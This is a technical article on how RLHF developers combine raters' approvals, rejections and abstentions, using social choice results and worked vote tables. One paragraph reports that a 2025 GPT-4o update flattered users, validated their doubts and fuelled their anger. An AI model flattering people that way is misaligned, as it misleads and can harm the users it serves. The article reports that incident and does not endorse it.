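# Aggregation rules for approval, rejection and abstention in pooled human feedback

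## What raters report and what training needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it to shape how language models answer, including how warm or blunt they are, how much they explain, and what they refuse. The judgements come from many people, who often disagree. Some approve of an answer, some reject it, and some give no verdict. Developers must combine these votes before a model can learn from them, and the method they choose can change which answer the model learns to give. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, addressed such problems long before language models existed.

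### From judgements to a trained model

A language model starts by learning to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard three-step recipe for turning it into an assistant. In the first step, developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing its text.

In the second step, developers collect human judgements. A *prompt* is the user's question or request, a *response* is one answer that the model generates, and a *rater* (called an "annotator" in much of the literature) is a person who judges responses. Typically a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number,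 the score of a response to a given prompt.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the *policy*, generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers need a reward model because human raters could never read all of these responses. They also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and a larger value of the parameter β makes this penalty weaker. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised case in which each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its score, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

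In this late stage of training, developers now use both RLHF and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and nobody needs to vote. Raters' votes still matter for all other tasks.

Some feedback comes from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check. It wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, but it did not blame the votes alone.

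Most reward models rest on pairwise comparisons and on one formula that links scores to choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}$$

where r(y) is the score of y. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the scores under which the choices that raters actually made are most probable.

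### Ballots, profiles and rules

When raters compare two responses, a rater who has no verdict has no obvious way to report that. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) reviews the rating scales of several major projects. Anthropic's 2022 scale had eight points and no zero, so every rater had to favor one response. The scales in OpenAI's work on summaries and Meta's work on Llama 2 and Llama 3 included a zero for "no preference".

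That zero describes a pair of responses, but from here on each vote concerns a single response: +1 for an approval, −1 for a rejection and 0 for an abstention. Alcantud and Laruelle (2016), in *Dis&approval voting*, studied elections with exactly these three options. They started from a weakness of approval voting. Voters can only approve a candidate or not, so non-approval may mean disapproval, indifference or not knowing enough to judge. A separate −1 identifies disapproval, but a 0 in their scheme still covers both the indifferent voter and the ignorant one, and a blank counts as 0 by default.

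A *ballot* is one rater's approvals, rejections and abstentions over a set of responses. A rater who likes the first of three responses, has no view on the second and dislikes the third casts the ballot (+1, 0, −1), one of 27 possible ballots. The *profile* is the collection of all raters' ballots. An *aggregation rule* maps every admissible profile to one collective result, which may be a winner, a ranking, or a score for each response.

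The *training signal* is the label or number that the training procedure finally receives for each response or pair of responses. Often nobody has written down a rule for turning the profile into this signal. Instead, developers put all the judgements into one loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), and fitting the model combines them implicitly. In the projects that Kagrecha and colleagues examined, this in effect averaged the judgements.

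Comparisons of aggregation rules often use five conditions. *Anonymity* means that the result stays the same if raters swap ballots with one another. *Neutrality* means that if two responses trade all their votes, they trade places in the result. *Unanimity* means that any judgment shared by every rater is also the collective judgment. *Independence* means that the collective result on an item, or a pair of items, depends only on the votes on that item or pair. *Monotonicity* means that a response never does worse because a rater raised its vote, for example from −1 to 0.

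Developers may want to violate one of these conditions, even though each sounds harmless. For example, they may drop anonymity when they have reason to trust some raters more than others. Some combinations of conditions are also impossible to satisfy, as Arrow's theorem shows for raters who submit full rankings.

### Estimating one opinion or combining many

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer one response and 40 prefer the other. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to this pair alone gives a score gap of ln(60/40), about 0.41, whatever the reason for the split.

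One possible reason for the split is error. All 100 raters may share the same standard, but the two responses are close in quality and 40 raters chose the worse one by mistake. In that case, one response is better by that standard, and hiring more raters is a sensible way to find out which. Another possibility is that 60 people want one thing, 40 want another, and all of them would answer the same way tomorrow. More raters would then only measure the split more precisely, and someone would still have to decide what a model should do for a population that divides 60 to 40.

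In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that standard RLHF methods assume a single "ground-truth" reward function, which people's choices reflect with some noise. If the raters in fact differ, fitting one reward model still merges their preferences, but nobody has chosen how. Halpern and colleagues similarly write that when raters inherently disagree, reward modelling "becomes a form of preference aggregation". They also grant that the usual approach has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree, and for those tasks it seems reasonable to treat feedback as noisy evidence of one reward function.

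Optimisation can amplify the majority's preference. If a starting model is equally likely to give either response and is trained on that gap of 0.41, then in the idealised case it gives the majority's response 60% of the time with β at 1 and 98% of the time with β at 10. The higher figure is a good outcome if the 40 raters made a mistake. If they hold a different view, the model gives the answer they wanted only 2% of the time.

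A developer cannot tell from single forced choices which reading is right. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for an interface that makes every rater pick a side, assuming that raters without a preference pick at random. An even split of labels then fits three different populations. Every rater may waver, choosing each response half the time, or half may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or no rater may have a preference. The labels follow the same distribution in all three cases, so collecting more of them does not help.

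Asking a rater the same question twice helps distinguish firm raters from wavering ones, who often change their answer. The proof assumes that the two answers are independent given the rater's type, but real raters who remember their first answer will look firmer than they are. To distinguish wavering raters from those with no preference, the developer has to let raters abstain.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the standard pipeline: that each person has a preference about a response, that the rating task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Work on diverse values has mostly challenged the third. But the first may also be false for some recorded answers, and if a rater had no preference, no rule for combining votes can recover one.

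*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what raters do when they don't have to choose one response. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on value-laden local questions. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants accepted or rejected each response separately. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three raters, so a procedure that kept only one winner would have discarded a response that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that several viewpoints were valid at once.

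The 79% is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and accepting responses independently at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. Still, raters who were free to approve several responses often did, and a single-winner format discards those approvals.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) distinguishes two problems in reward learning. Generalisation is extending people's judgements to responses that nobody has rated, and aggregation is deciding how to combine the judgements people gave. In Dai and Fleisig's assessment, RLHF research had worked almost exclusively on generalisation.

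Voting theory mostly studies elections with a fixed list of candidates, and it often assumes that every voter ranks all of them. A rater sees only a small sample of responses, and the reward model must then score text that no rater saw. This limits how much of voting theory applies. A rule may satisfy all the right conditions on the rated responses, but the reward model trained on its results may violate them on other text. Halpern and colleagues add that even a reward model with the desired properties need not produce a policy that has them.

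### One hundred raters and three responses

Suppose a developer shows 100 raters three responses to a prompt and lets them approve, reject or abstain on each. Response B might be a technical answer that few raters felt able to judge, and C a blunt one that nearly everybody had an opinion on. The *net score* is approvals minus rejections. The *approval ratio* is approvals divided by the total number of approvals and rejections, leaving out abstentions.

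| Response | Approvals | Rejections | Abstentions | Net score | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 62.5% |
| B | 12 | 2 | 86 | 10 | 86% |
| C | 52 | 46 | 2 | 6 | 53% |

A developer who counts only approvals picks C, which has 52 to A's 50. One who uses net score picks A, which scores 20, against 10 for B and 6 for C. One who uses approval ratio picks B, because 12 of the 14 people who gave a verdict on it approved. The three methods pick different winners from the same votes, though each is simple and has an obvious rationale.

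The same thing happens when raters submit rankings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting methods each put a different option first. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human preferences, concludes that choosing the method "is itself a value judgment".

The table lists only the totals for each response, which are enough for these three methods but do not give the full profile. Anywhere from 2 to 50 raters may have approved both A and C. If the number is 50, everyone who approved A also approved C, but if it is 2, the two responses appeal to almost entirely different people. A rule that compares responses rater by rater requires the actual number.

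B causes most of the difficulty because 86 people gave no verdict on it. Its ratio of 86% could come from the only 14 raters who understood the answer or from 14 unusually lenient ones, and the totals would be the same in both cases.

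## Deciding what an abstention means

Whether response B should win depends on why 86 raters gave no verdict on it, and an abstention alone does not record the reason.

### Why raters abstain

Some of the 86 may never have seen B, perhaps because they skipped a page or ran out of time. These abstentions carry no information about anyone's opinion of B.

Others may have read B but been unable to judge it, for example because they lacked the background to tell whether a technical answer was correct. The developer still doesn't learn whether these raters would approve of B, but does learn that B is hard to assess or that it went to the wrong people.

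An indifferent rater, by contrast, understood B and judged it neither good nor bad, so a neutral vote, halfway between approval and rejection, records that opinion accurately.

A rater can also be torn, for example because B is accurate but cruel. In pairwise comparisons, this is usually called incomparability. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study comparisons with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They attribute incomparability either to a problem with the judgement, where the rater lacks information, faces an ambiguous question or is somewhat irrational, or to a conflict between the rater's objectives, such as speed and safety in driving.

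Their model covers only real conflict between objectives. It scores each option separately on each objective, and incomparability becomes more likely as the gaps on the different objectives differ more. Suppose two responses are scored on accuracy and tact, with the model's constants set to 1 for the tendency towards indifference, 0 for the tendency towards incomparability and 1 for sensitivity to conflict. If the responses are level on both objectives, the most likely answer is "equivalent", at 48%. If one leads by three points on accuracy and trails by three on tact, "incomparable" has a probability of 94%. A standard reward model that adds both objectives into one score has a gap of zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

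A developer can test whether a rater who abstained is indifferent or torn by improving one response slightly, say by fixing a clumsy sentence, and asking again. An indifferent rater should now prefer the improved response, while a torn rater will probably still be unable to choose.

Finally, a rater may withhold a vote in protest, because every response on offer is bad or because the question itself seems wrong. Such an abstention does express disapproval, though not necessarily of B. (Raters can also abstain to sway the result, which is a matter of strategy.)

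In a field experiment during a French presidential election, voters abstained when the ballot let them. Alcantud and Laruelle mention an earlier argument that no rational voter would do this, because some other vote always serves the voter at least as well. They suggest that the voters who abstained preferred this to expressing a random or false opinion. If so, removing the option would add noise to the data.

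### Four encodings

Developers usually either drop an abstention, score it 0 on the scale from −1 to +1, split it into half an approval and half a rejection, or count it as a rejection. Here are the results for the three responses from the running example.

| Encoding | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it (approval share of the remaining votes) | 62.5% | 86% | 53% | B |
| Score it 0 (average vote) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | A |
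| Half a vote (approval share of all ballots) | 60% | 55% | 53% | A |
| Count it as a rejection (approval share of all ballots) | 50% | 12% | 52% | C |

B's approval share ranges from 12% to 86%, depending on how abstentions are counted. Counting abstentions as half votes always gives the same order as counting them as zeros and averaging, because the half-vote share equals 50% plus half the average vote. The two orders can differ if the developer adds up the votes instead of averaging them. If 900 more people abstained on B, its net score would still be 10, but its half-vote share would fall from 55% to 50.5%.

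It helps to treat the value of an abstention as a number w, where an approval is worth 1 and a rejection −1:

$$\text{score} = \text{approvals} - \text{rejections} + w \times \text{abstentions}$$

When w is 0, this is the net score, and when w is −1, every abstention counts as a rejection. A wins for any w between about −0.78 and 0.15, C wins below that range, and B wins above it. So the developer does not need an exact value, but A loses its lead over B if the average abstention is worth even a sixth of an approval.

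Dropping abstentions adds nothing to the data, but in effect it assumes that the 86 would have voted like the 14 who did, which puts w at 0.71 for B. The same assumption gives 0.25 for A and 0.06 for C. The assumption is reasonable if the 14 were a random draw from the 100, and much less so if they were the people who liked technical answers enough to read one.

Dropping an abstention suits raters who never saw the response, and often those who couldn't judge it. Counting it as zero or half a vote suits raters who were indifferent. Neither value suits a torn rater well, because both record a conflict as a mild opinion.

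Counting abstentions as rejections penalizes B heavily, but a developer might have a good reason to do it. If B gives medical advice and 86 of 100 raters couldn't verify it, the developer may want positive evidence before rewarding answers like it. Often, however, developers make this choice by accident when they design the feedback form. An approval-only form records neutral and opposed raters the same way, and as Lackner and Skowron (2022) point out in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, no rule applied afterwards can separate them.

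Legislatures face the same choice. The Italian Senate treated abstentions as votes against a measure until a 2017 reform, and now leaves them out of the count. In the Council of the European Union, an abstention cannot block a decision that requires unanimity, but it works as a vote against one that requires a qualified majority.

### How datasets have chosen

Christiano, Leike and colleagues made an early and influential choice in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and Atari game players from human comparisons. People watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called them equal, or reported that they could not compare them. A pick became a label with all its weight on the chosen clip. "Equal" became a 50/50 label, and the researchers left incomparable pairs out of the database.

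The two treatments have different effects on training. If P is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip, an equal pair adds this loss:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln P - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-P)$$

The loss on a tie is smallest at P = ½, so every tie pulls the two clips' predicted rewards together, while a discarded pair has no effect. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. Their comment was about simulated raters, who reported a tie whenever both clips earned the same reward.

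The buttons for these two categories read "tie" and "can't tell", and raters were instructed to use "can't tell" for clips they did not understand or found hard to evaluate. In a pendulum-balancing task, they were told to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen. So the discarded "incomparable" pairs were mostly, by design, cases where the rater could not judge, and there was no separate button for conflicts between objectives. A tie also produced the same label whether both pendulums had fallen or both were balanced. Separate votes on each clip would have recorded two rejections in the first case and two approvals in the second.

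In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label individual steps of AI-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They allowed neutral labels so that they could decide later whether to count them as positive or negative. Their reward model learned to predict the probability of each label, so changing that decision did not require new labels or retraining.

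Lightman and colleagues define "neutral" differently in their main text and their labelling instructions. In the main text, it marks ambiguity, such as a step that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but does not advance the solution. By the instructions' definition, neutral is a middle grade that a confident rater could give. They handled raters who could not complete the task separately, discarding those raters' labels before training.

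The later choice can greatly change a score. Suppose the reward model gives each of five steps a 50% chance of being positive, 40% of being neutral and 10% of being negative. Lightman and colleagues usually rated a whole solution by multiplying its step scores. If neutral counts as positive, each step scores 0.9 and the solution scores 0.59. If neutral counts as negative, each step scores 0.5 and the solution scores 0.03.

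Yet the choice hardly affected their results. They used the reward model to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. When they multiplied step scores, the chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time with neutral as positive and 77.4% with neutral as negative. When they used the lowest step score instead, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. The largest gap amounts to four problems, too few to show that either choice is better. Each problem also had one correct answer, so the result is a poor guide to what happens when raters abstain on a question of taste or politics.

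*VersaPRM* (2025) also uses three labels for reasoning steps, but its middle label is less ambiguous. A step is "OK" if it is correct and verifiable but redundant, or if it makes only partial progress. A step that would take extensive effort to verify is "BAD". Because the instructions treat an inability to check as a rejection before anyone records a label, nobody can undo that choice later.

Two projects from 2026 show that the old difficulties persist. The annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a separate "Tie" option but combines "Both bad / cannot judge" in one label, so a developer can't tell whether the rater rejected both responses or had no opinion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected ratings on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, but tests models only on the "much better" judgements because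 participants were inconsistent. When ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same response only 68% of the time, and "slightly better" judgements were especially unstable. The resulting test set is more reliable, but it can't show how a model handles close calls.

### What a draw measures

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether a draw means that two models are equal. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user enters a query, two anonymous language models answer it, and the user picks a winner or declares a draw. Rating systems borrowed from chess then update each model's rating. Under Elo, the best known of these systems, a model rated 1,100 should average 0.64 points per battle against one rated 1,000, with a draw worth half a point. A draw therefore earns the higher-rated model less than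 expected, so its rating falls and the other model's rises.

The data covered 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between search systems and 30,000 between models that process images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles were draws. Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems by going through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still predicted the draws.

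Ignoring draws improved predictions slightly, raising average accuracy by 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. These gains are relative. On the search data, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random did not improve accuracy, so the gain did not come from using less data.

Draws did correlate with the query. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on queries with a difficulty of 0, and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the most unequal pairs. This makes sense for a question like the capital of France, which both models answer correctly. The draw is then little evidence of which model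 is better in general.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, seems to disagree, finding that ties concentrate between models with small preference margins. Both findings could be true. Lee averages margins over many judgements of the same two models, which makes a modest rise in ties easy to see, while Tang and colleagues asked how well closeness predicts the result of a single battle. Lee also discards ties in the main analysis, calling this a best case for detecting a difference. Other ways of handling ties shrink the estimated margins. For example, if users who pick a side split 56 to 44 and a third of all users declare a draw, counting each draw as half a vote for each model reduces the split to 54 to 46.

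Reward models can still learn from ties, even if arena ratings ignore them. An arena rates models, and two unequal models can easily give equally good answers to a simple question, so a draw is poor evidence about the models. A reward model scores the answers themselves. If both answers name Paris as the capital of France and a rater calls them equal, a 50/50 label is correct for those two answers.

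### When silence is feedback

Sometimes people habitually abstain as a way of expressing approval or rejection. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from different sides of a screen. After each move, a trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

In 125 of the 227 training sessions studied by Loftin and colleagues, people usually rewarded correct moves but mostly stayed silent after mistakes. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both. In only 6 did they usually punish mistakes and stay silent after correct moves, and in 3 they rarely responded at all. The researchers had recruited dog trainers, who often learn to use rewards alone. In a later set of studies, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained dogs, robots, snakes and arrows. They regularly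 responded to both kinds of move in 86% of sessions and relied mainly on rewards in 11%.

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer by three numbers: how often the trainer stays silent after a move they consider correct, how often they stay silent after one they consider wrong, and how often they misjudge a move. A trainer with rates of 10%, 90% and 5% is silent after 14% of the moves that are in fact correct and 86% of those that are wrong. If a move was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, this trainer's silence makes it 86% likely to be wrong. If a trainer is equally likely to stay silent after correct and wrong moves, silence provides no information about the move.

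The experiments support this idea, although one of the comparisons does not test it. The researchers' probabilistic learner mastered the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a learner that dropped silences and 19% for one that scored them 0. But this version of the probabilistic learner assumed that silence was equally likely after right and wrong moves, so it ignored silences too. Its advantage must have come from how it used explicit rewards and punishments.

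The better evidence comes from a second study, mostly of people with dog-training experience. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues) reports that a learner which also inferred each trainer's habits mastered the task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence. Only 26 people finished training at least one dog, but the difference was statistically significant.

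That learner scores each move as approvals minus rejections plus w times the number of silences, and picks the move with the highest score. This is the earlier formula, except that the weight w is estimated from the trainer's behaviour instead of fixed by the developer. The weight becomes negative for a trainer who mainly rewards and positive for one who mainly punishes.

This method would be harder to apply to pooled feedback on language models. A developer would need to estimate a separate w for each rater, which requires enough votes from each one. The dog also had one correct response to each rat, so explicit feedback soon revealed which moves were right, and the learner could then check whether the trainer had stayed silent after right moves or wrong ones. Contested questions may have no correct answer to check abstentions against.

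### Questions for a form designer

A better form can record what a formula would otherwise have to guess. Before collecting votes, its designer can ask:

1. Can we tell whether the rater saw the response? The software can log this without asking anyone. A blank should stay a blank and never turn into a neutral vote by default.
2. Can raters report that they are unable to judge? *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. Frequent use may point to an ambiguous item or unclear criteria. Christiano and colleagues did the opposite in their Atari task, asking raters to keep "can't tell" to a minimum, which may have pushed some doubtful cases into the other categories.
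3. Does the middle option have one meaning? "Neither good nor bad" describes indifference, while "neutral" might also cover doubt or a lack of progress. The numbers on the scale matter too. Alcantud and Laruelle cite evidence that voters reject candidates less often on a scale of 1, 0 and −1 than on one of 2, 1 and 0, although adding up the same votes gives the same winner on both.
4. Where can a torn rater report a conflict? One option is "good in some ways, bad in others". Another is to ask about accuracy and tact separately, which takes longer but also shows what the conflict is.
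5. Can a rater reject every response, or object to the question? These need separate options, and neither should share a button with "cannot judge".
6. Will the original answers survive? If the developer stores the reasons and encodes them only afterwards, a bad encoding is easy to replace.

Separate abstain buttons for different reasons slow raters down, and some raters will not use them carefully. A faster design keeps a single abstain button and asks for the reason in a random sample of cases.

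Even a sample could settle B's case. Suppose we estimate from it that 80 of the 86 abstainers could not judge B and 6 were indifferent. If we drop the 80 and split the 6 evenly between approval and rejection, B's approval share is 15 out of 20, or 75%, which beats A under any of the four encodings of A's abstentions. But if 70 could not judge B, 10 were indifferent and 6 abstained because they found B unacceptable, counting those 6 as rejections gives B a share of 17 out of 30, or 57%. B would then lose to A if the developer dropped or split A's abstentions, and win only if they all counted as rejections.

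## Counting the votes: majority, quota, net score and ratio

After deciding what an abstention means, a developer has to turn the totals into a result. Suppose the developer counts every abstention as a neutral vote. In the simplest case, the developer has one response to accept, reject or leave undecided.

### One response at a time

Under simple majority, a response passes if it has more approvals than rejections, fails if it has fewer, and stays undecided if the numbers are equal. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952) that simple majority is the only rule that satisfies three conditions. His proof covers choices between two alternatives, such as accepting and rejecting, and rules that return exactly one result for every possible combination of votes.

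Anonymity still means that the result stays the same if raters swap ballots. Neutrality now concerns the two verdicts instead of two responses, so a neutral rule has no bias towards accepting or rejecting. If every approval becomes a rejection and every rejection an approval, the result must flip too, and an undecided response must stay undecided.

The remaining condition, positive responsiveness, requires that if a response is accepted or undecided and one rater raises their vote, for example from 0 to +1, the response is then accepted. A single rater can therefore break any tie. This condition is stronger than monotonicity, which only requires that the response does no worse after the change.

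The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the numbers of approvals, rejections and neutral votes matter. If approvals equal rejections, reversing every vote leaves these numbers unchanged, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality also requires the result to reverse, and only "undecided" satisfies both conditions. Response B from the running example has 12 approvals and 2 rejections. If ten of the approvals become neutral votes, B is tied at 2 to 2 and undecided. Changing one of the ten back to an approval makes B accepted, by positive responsiveness, and changing back the other nine keeps it accepted. The same steps work whenever approvals outnumber rejections. By neutrality, a response is rejected whenever rejections outnumber approvals.

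The conditions also imply that w, the weight the earlier formula gave to an abstention, must be zero. If all 100 raters abstain, reversing the votes changes nothing, so a neutral rule must leave the response undecided. The formula scores that response 100w, which is zero only if w is zero.

### Stricter thresholds and quorums

Simple majority accepts all three responses in the running example, including C, which 46 of 100 raters rejected. A developer who finds this too lenient can choose a stricter rule, but every alternative to simple majority violates at least one of the conditions of May's theorem.

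| Rule | A (50 to 30) | B (12 to 2) | C (52 to 46) | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | accept | accept | accept | none |
| Absolute majority: at least 51 approvals | reject | reject | accept | neutrality |
| Quota of 40 approvals | accept | reject | accept | neutrality |
| Margin of 10 votes either way | accept | accept | undecided | positive responsiveness |
| Veto: any rejection blocks | reject | reject | reject | neutrality |
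| Quorum of 50 verdicts, then simple majority | accept | reject | accept | neutrality and positive responsiveness |

A quota rule accepts a response when its approvals reach a set threshold and otherwise rejects it. A quota of 40 accepts both a response with 40 approvals and 60 rejections and one with 60 approvals and 40 rejections, whereas a neutral rule would have to give opposite results when approvals and rejections are swapped. An absolute majority is a quota of more than half the raters. Under any quota, an abstention has the same effect as a rejection because neither adds an approval.

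Neutrality is often a reasonable thing to give up. If rewarding a harmful answer does more damage than discarding a good one, the developer has a reason to favour rejection and can set a high quota. A low quota suits warning labels, where five raters who spot a problem may be enough. (Quotas can also contradict one another when several labels are logically linked, which is a separate problem.)

A required margin treats acceptance and rejection alike but leaves close cases open. This might be useful for C, which has a net score of 6. If the 98 raters who gave a verdict on C had all tossed coins, the net score would have been at least that far from zero about 60% of the time. Under a margin of 10, C stays undecided, and the developer can collect more votes or leave C out of training. The drawback is that one more approval no longer breaks a tie.

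A veto is the most cautious of these rules, and its effect depends heavily on the number of raters. If each rater has a 1% chance of rejecting a good response by mistake, the response survives a panel of three 97% of the time, but a pool of 100 only 37% of the time. A veto therefore suits a small panel of careful reviewers better than a large crowd. If only one designated reviewer holds the veto, the rule is also no longer anonymous.

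Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study vetoes over the deployment of AI systems, where one failed safety or compliance check may block a release. They point out that a mixture of options can satisfy everybody when no single option does. In one example, three stakeholders each score three options, and their minimum acceptable scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. Every option falls below somebody's minimum. But choosing the options at random with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% gives the stakeholders average scores of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, so all three accept.

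A developer could implement such a mixture by sending different users to different versions of a system, but this works only if the stakeholders care about averages. A reviewer who vetoes a version because it is dangerous will probably not accept it even for a quarter of users.

A participation quorum is meant to prevent a handful of raters from deciding for everyone, but it has a worse defect than the other rules: it violates even monotonicity, because an additional rejection can help a response pass. With a quorum of 50 verdicts, a response with 49 approvals and no rejections fails. If one of the abstainers then rejects it, the response has 50 verdicts, 49 of them approvals, and passes.

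A minimum number of approvals avoids this. The developer might require at least 25 approvals and more approvals than rejections. A response with 49 approvals and no rejections then passes, B still fails with 12 approvals, and an extra rejection can never help a response pass.

### What singles out the net score

For one response, it makes no difference whether a developer asks for a positive net score or an approval ratio above 50%, because both mean that approvals outnumber rejections. The two measures diverge when the developer ranks several responses. If a *verdict* is any approval or rejection, they are related as follows:

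$$\text{net score} = \text{verdicts} \times (2 \times \text{approval ratio} - 1)$$

For A, this gives 80 × 0.25, or 20. B has a much higher ratio but only 14 verdicts, so its net score is 10.

If all responses have the same number of verdicts, net score and ratio rank them identically. Otherwise, extra verdicts at the same ratio raise the net score of a popular response and lower that of an unpopular one. For example, two responses with a ratio of 40% have net scores of −2 and −20 if the first received 10 verdicts and the second 100. The difference in net score is sensible if all raters saw both responses and many were indifferent to the first. If the software showed the first response to fewer people, the difference reflects the developer's sampling.

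Alcantud and Laruelle proved that, among rules that ignore who cast each ballot, only choosing winners by net score satisfies three conditions. The conditions, stated for elections, apply equally to raters and responses.

*Consistency* requires that if some responses win in both of two separate groups of raters, exactly those responses win when the developer pools the groups. *Faithfulness* requires that when there is only one rater, the responses the rater approves win. If the rater approves none, the responses the rater is neutral about win, and if the rater rejects everything, all responses tie. *Compensation* requires a tie among all responses whenever each has as many approvals as rejections, even if one response has 50 of each and another has none.

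The proof adds and removes groups of raters until the winner is obvious. In the running example, it goes like this:

1. Duplicate every rater. By consistency, the winner stays the same. A now has 100 approvals and 60 rejections, B has 24 and 4, and C has 104 and 92.
2. Add 172 raters whose approvals and rejections balance on each response, with 20 of each for A, 86 of each for B and 2 of each for C. By compensation, these raters on their own would produce a three-way tie, so by consistency they do not affect the winner.
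3. Every response now has exactly 172 neutral votes. Compensation and consistency together imply that only the totals matter, so these votes might as well come from 172 raters who are neutral about everything. Remove them. This leaves 200 raters, who split 120 to 80 on A, 110 to 90 on B and 106 to 94 on C.
4. Each response has at least 80 rejections, which might as well come from 80 raters who reject everything. Remove them too.
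5. All 120 remaining raters approve A, while 10 of them reject B and 14 reject C. By faithfulness, A would win with any one of these raters alone. It is the only response for which this is true, so by consistency A wins.

Each condition is necessary. A rule that always declares a tie satisfies consistency and compensation but not faithfulness. A rule that follows the rater when there is only one, but declares a tie when there are more, satisfies everything except consistency. Without compensation, a developer could count each approval twice and subtract each rejection once. Alcantud and Laruelle compare a candidate with 1 approval, no rejections and 5 neutral votes to one with 3 approvals and 3 rejections. The first wins by 1 to 0 on net score, but the second wins by 3 to 2 if each approval counts twice.

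The approval ratio satisfies faithfulness and compensation, provided that a response without verdicts gets 50%. It must therefore violate consistency. Here is an example with two groups of 100 raters each, in which many abstain:

| Response | Approval ratio in group 1 | Approval ratio in group 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 of 10 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 39 of 110 (35%) |
| Y | 80 of 100 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

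X has the higher ratio in each group, but Y has the higher ratio overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It could easily happen to a developer who buys ratings from two companies, one with lenient raters and one with strict ones.

The net score consistently puts Y ahead, in both groups and overall, but that doesn't make it right. Among the people who gave a verdict, X did better in both groups, and Y leads mainly because most of its verdicts came from the lenient group. The developer can avoid the problem by having each group judge every response equally often, and no counting rule is a good substitute for doing so.

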